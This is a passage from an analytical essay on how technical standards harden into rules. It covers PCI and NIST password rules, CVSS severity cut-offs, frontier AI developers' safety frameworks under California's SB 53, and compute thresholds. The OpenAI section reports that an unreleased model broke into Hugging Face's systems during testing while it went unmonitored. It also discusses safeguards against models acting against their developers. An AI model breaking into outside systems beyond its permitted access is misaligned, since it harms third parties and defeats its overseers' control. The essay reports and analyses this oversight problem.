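| Letters and numbers | Systems must not require a mixture | Passwords must contain both |
| Regular changes | Systems must not require them | Every 90 days if the password is the only factor, unless the system continuously analyses the security of accounts |

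A firm can follow both the PCI and NIST rules on password length and regular changes by requiring 15 characters and analysing its accounts instead of forcing changes. But a federal agency that takes card payments cannot follow both texts exactly, because PCI requires passwords to contain letters and numbers, and NIST prohibits such a requirement. The PCI requirement, which the website WithPCI reproduces, became mandatory on 31 March 2025, four months before NIST's prohibition.

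The stated objective of the card industry council's 90-day rule is to prevent anyone from using an undetected stolen password indefinitely, according to WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*. This is a fair aim, but a password stolen at a random moment would still work for 45 days on average, and one industry study found that criminals used half of stolen logins within twelve hours. The council has also narrowed the rule. According to PCI SSC's online FAQ, it does not apply where users need a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

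### How far practice followed

Five years after NIST's reversal, websites had adopted little of the newer advice. Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, examined 120 of the most popular sites and found that only 13% followed all the relevant best practices. About 45% still required certain types of character, and 75% let users choose the most common passwords, such as "abc123456".

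Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology then automated account creation to test more than 20,000 sites. *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985*, Help Net Security's summary of their results, reports that 75% of sites accepted passwords shorter than eight characters, 12% accepted a single character, and 88% accepted passwords already exposed in known breaches.

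A site that accepts a one-character password follows neither Burr's advice nor the newer guidance, so his advice doesn't explain the rules on many of these sites. The 45% that require particular types of character are better evidence that an old rule has survived. The failure to block common passwords probably has more to do with the work involved, since someone has to obtain a list and write the code to check passwords against it.

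The best evidence on a withdrawn rule comes from Germany, where the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stopped recommending regular password changes at the start of 2020. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) compares companies before and after the withdrawal, using answers from 54 companies in 2019, 52 in 2020, 63 in 2022 and 80 in 2023.

The researchers asked companies to describe their password policies. In 2019, 72.2% mentioned regular password changes, and in 2023, 35.0% did. When the researchers also asked about regular changes directly in 2023, the figure rose to 45%. Some companies had evidently forgotten to mention the rule, and some probably had in 2019 too, so the fair comparison is between 72.2% and 35.0%. The share requiring a change every 90 days fell from 33.3% to 6.2%.

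Companies seem to have responded to the BSI in particular. In 2019, two years after NIST's reversal, only one company in that year's sample said explicitly that it did not use regular password changes. The BSI also continued to suggest mixing several character types, and companies' rules on this hardly changed.

The samples are limited because Gerlitz and colleagues recruited through the BSI's own newsletter and different companies answered each time. Readers of a security newsletter probably hear about new advice sooner than most, although a quarter of those surveyed in 2020 did not know about the change. The share of companies with the old rule may well be higher than 45% among those that pay less attention.

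### What auditors had to do with it

There is little evidence that auditors are the reason companies keep requiring regular password changes. Of the companies that still required them in 2023, 36 gave reasons. The most common reason, given by 17, was that the changes improved security. Five cited official requirements, four cited their chief executive or internal policy, and three cited customers. Four said they had no other way to detect stolen passwords. Only one respondent, whose company was dropping the rule, mentioned an auditor, who "still has to be convinced".

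Auditors may have more influence than that suggests, because some of the customers and official rules on the list presumably impose their requirements through audits. Gerlitz and colleagues report that participants cited PCI DSS as one of these requirements. An assessor who asks a shop with password-only logins to have passwords changed every 90 days is applying the standard correctly, so any complaint should go to the council that wrote it.

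Audits can also spread new advice. German companies can use the BSI's handbook to gain certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year, so Gerlitz and colleagues expected changes to the handbook to reach industry within three years. That period had ended by January 2023, and 45% of the companies surveyed still had the rule. But most of them did not hold a security certificate, so this is weak evidence of how well the audits worked.

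In an earlier paper on the 2019 data, *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number*, Gerlitz, Häring and Smith (2021) compared the rules on length, complexity and password age in 64 policies and found that at most seven were identical. The companies had not simply copied one official policy. Each had adapted the old advice, and someone inside each company had to decide to undo it.

### How a severity score is built

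PCI DSS relies more openly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. The newest version, 4.0, came out in 2023, but card industry scans still use version 3.1 where possible, according to *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, documentation from the scanning company Praetorian.

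An analyst who scores a flaw first rates how easily someone could exploit it. Can they attack over the internet (AV), and is the attack straightforward (AC)? Do they need an account (PR) or help from a user (UI)? The analyst then rates how much the attacker could read (C, for confidentiality), alter (I, for integrity) or shut down (A, for availability). Each answer has a fixed number. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 combines them like this:

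Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Base score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

(If the impact is zero, so is the score.)

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet read all of a program's data, without an account or another user's help. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The high loss of confidentiality counts as 0.56 and the other two losses as 0, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total is 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, a "high" score.

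The CVSS base score does not depend on whether criminals are using the flaw or what data the program holds. It is the same for every owner of the software, so one analyst can publish it for everybody. That is its main attraction, but it is also why FIRST tells users that CVSS measures severity and that they should not use it alone to assess risk. FIRST provides further ratings that owners can use to adjust the score for known attacks and their own circumstances.

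### Two flaws that score 7.5

A hypothetical shop has two flaws of exactly this kind, one in its checkout software and one in a program that stores product photos. The chances and losses below are invented, but the scores follow FIRST's formulas.

| | Checkout flaw | Photo flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| What an attacker could read | Customers' card numbers | Photos already on the shop's website |
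| Known attacks | Criminals share a working tool | None, and no proof that an attack works |
| Score after the owner's adjustments | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| Chance of an attack this year | 20% | 0.1% |
| Loss if it happens | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $1 |

FIRST's adjustments rank the flaws correctly, but a shop that divided its time in proportion to the adjusted scores would still spend far too much of it on photos.

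A third flaw might let anyone crash the website but not read any data. High loss of availability also counts as 0.56, so this flaw scores 7.5 too. According to the FAQ of the card industry's council, PCI SSC, scanning vendors must not fail a firm for a flaw that can only put a system out of service. The council recognized that flaws with equal scores did not pose equal danger to card data, but it made no similar exception for the photos.

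### From score to cut-off

An external scan passes only if it finds no flaws ranked "medium" or "high", according to PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024). In practice, a base score of 4.0 or more is an automatic failure, as Tenable's *PCI DSS compliance* explains. Some problems cause a failure whatever their score, such as default accounts that anyone could log in to. A firm can dispute a mistaken finding. PCI DSS lets firms meet many requirements in their own way, but WithPCI shows that external scans are not among them.

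The council's rules for scans inside a firm's own network are much closer to FIRST's view. According to Tevora's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Vulnerability Scanning*, CVSS is optional for internal scans, and a firm can rank flaws by its own method if it can explain that method. The council's advice on ranking, also on WithPCI, lists the score as one of several considerations. The council also warns that several low or medium flaws on one system may together pose a high risk, which a cut-off applied to each flaw separately will miss.

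The US government has used cut-offs too. In 2019 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days if their CVSS scores were "critical" and within 30 days if they were "high". The order was binding, so it gave the scores legal force inside the government, although FIRST had only ever offered them as a description.

Recent data show that a severity cut-off is a poor way to pick out the flaws that attackers use. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported more than 100,000 flaws for the year by mid-November, of which attackers exploit about 1.4%, or roughly 1,400, according to the security firm VulnCheck. Suppose that 95,000 of the 100,000 score at least 4.0, including every exploited one. If a firm fixed every flaw scoring 4.0 or higher, about 1.5% of the flaws it fixed would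 be ones that attackers use, hardly better than if it had picked at random. Suppose instead that the cut-off is 7.0, which 50,000 flaws reach, including 1,200 of the exploited ones. The figure rises to 2.4%, but the firm now misses 200 flaws that attackers use.

These shares are assumptions, and the test probably understates the cut-off's usefulness a little. No shop runs all the affected software, so a single shop may have a dozen findings instead of 95,000. Nobody knows about every attack, and attackers may ignore some flaws because most firms have fixed them. Still, the 1.4% is so low that no plausible correction would make a score of 4.0 a reliable sign of danger.

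### The case for a crude line

A small shop can act on a cut-off without understanding it. It may have no security staff, and assessing the real danger of each flaw could take longer than installing the update that removes it. If an update costs $50 of someone's time and a proper assessment costs $200, the shop should install every update without assessing the flaws. It would then fix the photo flaw for a poor reason, but the fix would cost only $50.

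Using a published score with a fixed cutoff also limits the shop's influence over the scan it pays for. The shop chooses its scanning vendor, as a company chooses its SOC 2 auditor, and a vendor free to judge each flaw on its merits would be under pressure to dismiss most of them. With the cutoff, two honest vendors that find the same flaw should reach the same result, and a lenient one is easier to catch. The shop isn't neutral either, because banks and cardholders bear part of the loss when card numbers leak.

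These arguments weaken as a firm grows. A bank with 20,000 findings cannot fix them all this week, and staff who work through every flaw scored above 4.0 may reach the checkout flaw too late. A large firm can also afford to hire people who know which systems matter.

CISA introduced a simple rule that was better targeted than a severity cutoff. In November 2021 it began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using and gave federal agencies a deadline to fix each one, often two weeks. It noted that attackers did not rely only on "critical" flaws and had sometimes combined several with lower scores. A small organization can check such a list as easily as a score. But CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so an organization that fixed only the listed flaws would be exposed to the first attacks on any other.

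## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers in law and in court

The developers of the most capable AI models write, and can rewrite, the safety documents that legislators, investors and plaintiffs now use to judge them. By contrast, a shop that fails a card-industry scan cannot change the cut-off, because it did not write the standard. Anthropic went through nine versions of its safety document between September 2023 and July 2026. In January 2026 California began requiring large developers to have such documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second one to satisfy the law.

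### What the first versions promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. The company made conditional promises to prepare for dangers that did not exist yet. If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and defined only the nearest levels in detail.

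Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition of launching its own models, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies and eventually inform laws. These aims can conflict, because a company needs an internal rule it can follow but may want to show governments something more ambitious.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document" for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks. OpenAI scored each model's risk from low to critical after accounting for safeguards. It could release a model only if the score was medium or below. It could keep developing a model only if the score was high or below, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris.

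Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company defined "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and planned to test models often enough to notice when one was approaching such a level. It described the framework as exploratory and expected to change it.

### How Anthropic revised its policy

In its public record of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the first version of its safety framework. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one field, the tests were not designed to show the promised sixfold safety margin between the models tested and the danger point.

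In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, and replaced its preset tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It had sensible reasons, since rushing had made the tests worse and nobody knew how to measure the buffer reliably. But it had also removed two requirements it had just missed, without having to explain itself to an examiner, as a bank would if its yearly model review were late.

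Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into effect. It stopped promising protection against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the main danger was misuse of a model by large numbers of people rather than theft by a few employees. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

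Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

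The thresholds had also proved harder to use than Anthropic expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are already available.

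Some of the new policy is stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must say when it thinks a risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models would pose much the same risk anyway. An outside expert must review some of these reports. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to demand a review and must approve the reviewer. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the completely unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

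In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, thought that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right, but the revision also changed what an outsider can check. Critics could use the 2025 text to ask whether adequate safeguards were in place before a model's release, but now they can mostly ask whether Anthropic published its reasons for thinking the benefits justified the risks, a test the company can pass by writing a report.

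Two conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with an extremely capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay its own models until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

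A company can also do more than its written policy requires. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes this delay among its voluntary steps, alongside proposals for legislation. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current.

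### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI loosened its framework before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), OpenAI could do this even for a model with critical risks. OpenAI also removed mass persuasion from the risks the framework tracks.

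OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same revision as stricter because it better explained what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the structure was more sensible, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

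In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its own. It also extended its safety reviews to some unreleased models that it used on a large scale inside the company.

OpenAI's framework came under more pressure in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

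The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in conditional promises. If a company's safeguards depend on its estimate of a model's abilities, they don't take effect when that estimate is too low. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made constant monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing. It described its new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

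On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical level, and it said in *Path to Astra* that this called for stronger safeguards. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to tell the public about a dangerous ability before release. But it is unclear how well the framework is staffed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insisted that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

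### How the law took over the form

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to create and carry out comprehensive safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped a milder bill, SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In an earlier analysis, the committee said that safeguards based on thin evidence might prove useless, but that by the time the evidence was strong, it might be too late to act.

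California's SB 53 lets each company choose its own safeguards. Since 1 January 2026, developers above a computing threshold and with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

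The law therefore made a voluntary practice compulsory without specifying its content. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and later described it as formalising what responsible developers already did. This is close to the *legal endogeneity* that Edelman found in employment law, where judges gradually came to defer to employers' procedures. California's legislators, however, adopted the companies' practice openly, as Anthropic had hoped.

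A company can still change its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A developer that had promised six weeks of testing before any major release but was running late could apparently cut the promise to three weeks, release the model the next day and publish its justification the following month. Critics would notice, and the explanation might be embarrassing, but nobody has to approve the change.

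The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-week delay would cost the developer $300 million. Suppose also that if it broke its promise, the attorney general would certainly find out and win, and the developer would spend $5 million on the case and pay a $1 million penalty. In Parrillo's terms, following the framework costs $300 million and ignoring it costs $6 million. The penalty alone would not make the company wait, though worried customers or investors might.

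New York and the European Union have taken up the same idea with different penalties.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: safety chapter of the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
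| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead.

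The EU's Code resembles the aviation circulars that Parrillo's interviewees described. A developer need not sign it, but one that doesn't must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements, which is probably more work. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office their full framework, while the public may see only a summary. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, and its fines could change the calculation above. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. Even with a 60% chance of such a fine, breaking the promise would have an expected cost of $360 million, and the company would do better to wait.

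Smaller developers can now start from a template. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a sample framework based mainly on the EU Code, with blank sections for a developer to fill in (METR, 2025). METR was also the first to propose responsible scaling policies, and OpenAI says its legal document draws on that proposal. Companies adopted the idea and European regulation later incorporated it, so METR's template derives partly from its own proposal. A template can help a new company avoid leaving out something important, but, as with template SOC 2 reports, it can also produce a document with little information about the company that signed it.

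### Separate documents for the law

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this rather than using its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said would remain voluntary and describe what it believed best practice should be. In a footnote to the current version of that policy, Anthropic explains that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning there and that it deals with legal definitions such as California's elsewhere.

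OpenAI did much the same on 28 May 2026. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, would explain how it met its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers both California's law and the EU Code, and OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company's legal department oversees updates to it.

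A company has good reasons to keep its legal document separate from its safety policy. If every sentence of an ambitious policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would want to remove the ambitious sentences. Engineers also need definitions that suit their work, which may not match a statute's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A separate legal document gives the attorney general something definite to enforce and leaves the company free to aim higher in its policy.

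The EU Code requires developers to address harmful manipulation, a risk OpenAI had dropped from its own framework in 2025, so the subject reappears in the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but so far it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to watch for abuse after release.

But the split also means that the law protects only the more cautious text. When Anthropic published its compliance document, it said SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it abandoned the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This did not contradict its earlier statement, because it made the change openly and explained it at length. But the law did not prevent the change, because that commitment was in the voluntary document.

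OpenAI's legal document gives the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It says it "may" seek advice from outside experts, whereas Anthropic's voluntary policy requires outside review in some circumstances. Comparing two different companies is imperfect, but the difference is what one would expect if lawyers are more careful with enforceable promises.

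OpenAI also cites SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification as evidence that it protects its models from theft. Both are relevant, but without seeing OpenAI's SOC 2 report, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor examined the computers that hold unreleased models.

Voluntary policies still matter legally when a company keeps them separate from its compliance document. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers statements in either one. If a company claimed in its voluntary policy to have a safeguard that did not exist, the attorney general could probably still act. A company that changes a goal faces much less legal risk, because a goal is not a statement of fact. On balance, the separation protects the voluntary policy from lawyers but also leaves it easy to abandon.

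### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came before OpenAI had separated its documents. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" risk for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the Preparedness Framework at the time required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

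OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could both hack and work independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty appears to have followed.

Both sides had a reasonable argument, Midas from the wording and OpenAI from the purpose behind it. The FDA had a similar problem with Part 11, whose literal wording covered more than the agency wanted to enforce. But the FDA was clarifying a rule for other people to follow, while OpenAI was interpreting its own promise after being accused of breaking it.

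The same accusation would probably be harder to make under OpenAI's new legal document, which defines tiers of hacking ability but does not attach a specific safeguard to each one. Instead, OpenAI promises to fit its safeguards to the model "as appropriate". A critic could argue that the safeguards were inappropriate, but could no longer point to a missing one.

### Safety statements as evidence

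Families who have sued chatbot companies use safety policies much as the plaintiffs suing Toyota used its coding rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model before Google did. In an amended complaint, they cited successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, alleging that the company had weakened the rules on conversations about suicide before Adam's death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product and got around its safeguards.

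These are allegations, but the successive versions may be especially useful evidence. A plaintiff who relies on an industry standard must argue that a reasonable company would have followed it, whereas a company's own earlier, stricter rule is evidence that it knew about the danger and could have done more. The company may have had a good reason for the change, and publishing that reason at the time could help it show this.

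The frontier frameworks are poorly suited to such cases. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework to address severe harms such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so following it is no evidence that a chatbot is safe for a distressed teenager. If a company offered compliance as evidence of that safety, the drift would resemble Bard's attempt to present device clearance as a finding of safety.

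Two suits from autumn 2026 use statements by company leaders for opposing purposes. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

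On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

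Neither set of quotations proves much alone. Executives who share a worry can call for a slowdown without having agreed on anything, and a warning about what AI might do in the future is not an admission that today's product is unlawful. But a cautious company lawyer who read both complaints might advise an executive not to say that AI is dangerous or that the industry should slow down.

The antitrust claim could also make safety frameworks harder to write. The subscribers' case is reportedly about public statements, not Anthropic's promise to delay its models until its precautions match its competitors'. But a lawyer might still worry about any text that makes a company's decision to delay depend on what its rivals do.

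### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Liability can also make a company disclose more. Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares in October 2026, and investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document. One risk it disclosed came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for when AI research by AI systems dramatically speeds up progress. The company warned that it might not notice such an acceleration until afterwards.

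*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces two amendments Anthropic made to that passage over the next two weeks. The first, on 2 November, added that this had already happened. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The second amendment, a day later, said the company had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

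Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time. Investors were the first audience for a safety decision that Anthropic had designed for its own managers. Anthropic probably made the first amendment because a company can get into trouble for describing a risk as merely possible when it has already occurred. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to have made Anthropic more candid, at least about what has already happened.

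The wording of the determination may still matter for safety. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. A finding about future models does not obviously trigger that duty. METR had already reviewed part of an earlier report, but Anthropic has not said exactly what the new determination will require.

### Binding promises or liability for harm

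Anthropic says it cannot safely follow its best recommendations alone because careless rivals would overtake it, which is a good argument for binding frameworks. A law that applied the same minimum requirements to every large developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Anthropic agrees in its policy, writing that the best approach would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

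SB 53 holds each developer to promises that the developer wrote itself, so a developer that promises more has more ways to break the law. One that promises very little is less likely to face action from the attorney general, even though its models may be more dangerous. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to keep their frameworks vague, although customers, staff and investors may reward stronger promises, and a framework with too little content may not satisfy the statute.

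It is too early to say how strong this effect is. Anthropic weakened its main commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the attorney general was enforcing a different document, and the company gave other plausible reasons. OpenAI added its exception for competition in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The cautious wording of OpenAI's legal framework is better evidence, though companies wrote vague safety policies long before anyone could fine them.

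The draft SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company could not reduce this liability by promising less, because it would depend on what the model did. Anthropic's proposals for a federal law would also leave some room for harmed people to sue. Anthropic wrote that federal law should not block claims under state statutes or common law outside the specific functions Congress chose to take over.

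Evaluators inside a company could check facts that outsiders now have to take on trust. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggests how this could help. METR had access to the unredacted text and concluded, Zinner reports, that the public version understated how much AI progress had accelerated. Anthropic chose to allow that review, but a government evaluator would not need an invitation and might see test results before a release, while the company could still delay the model.

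The bankers' experience suggests that evaluators who work in the same company for years would develop their own views about which tests matter, and that the company would probably start running those tests whether or not they suited the next model. Evaluators might also come to depend on the company's engineers to explain its systems. These problems seem worth risking if the alternative is relying on the companies' own reports, but Congress would need to specify what the evaluators should judge. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

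## Thresholds, benchmarks and voluntary standards for AI

A government evaluator inside an AI company would need a yardstick for the company's models. Lawmakers, customers and forecasters already use several: the amount of computing that went into a model, a voluntary risk framework from NIST, an international management standard, and tests of what models can do. People now rely on all of them for more than their makers intended, though to different degrees.

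A test's scores can also stop tracking the ability it was meant to measure, for example because every new model passes. This problem is separate from drift, because people can use a test that still works as proof of something else. New questions can fix the test, but they don't correct exaggerated claims about what the scores mean.

### A stopgap that became a statute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models. It left the Commerce Department to define those models. Until it did, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

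The stopgap threshold of 10²⁶ operations remained in use after the order ended. California's legislature had already put it into the vetoed SB 1047, and used it again in SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the total includes computation used for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, while the European Union set its threshold at a tenth of that.

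| | Threshold | What happens above it | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports to the government | Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes a report on each new model and, if its revenue exceeds $500 million, a safety framework | State legislature |
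| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | European Commission |

Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

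6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one.

The estimate can be far too high for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. An outsider who multiplied by all the parameters would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for SB 53 to cover the model. But each token is processed with only the active parameters, and counting those gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold.

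Even an exact count would leave out the computing a model uses after release, and a model that reasons about a problem for an hour can often solve what it could not solve in a second. A small model that learns from a large model's answers picks up some of the large model's ability, but the formula counts only the small model's training. Training methods also improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below all the thresholds for general models. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, quite ordinary models exceed the thresholds.

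The threshold does have advantages. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and it spares universities and small companies from rules written for the largest companies. Legislators still use it roughly as the order did, to decide whose models deserve a closer look. But the threshold is now written into state law. The Commerce Department could have replaced the order's figure by itself, while California needs new legislation to change its own. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions, but the final law only has the state's technology department recommend changes.

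Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks California can keep up because it passes hundreds of bills a year, but worries that a similar federal law could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up". That would be drift in Hacker's sense, as happened with the minimum wage.

### NIST's framework as a legal defence

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company with a program for screening job applicants might decide who is responsible for it, list the people it could harm, test it for bias and act on the results. NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept and did not set a limit on bias, so it is hard to say what "complying" with the framework means.

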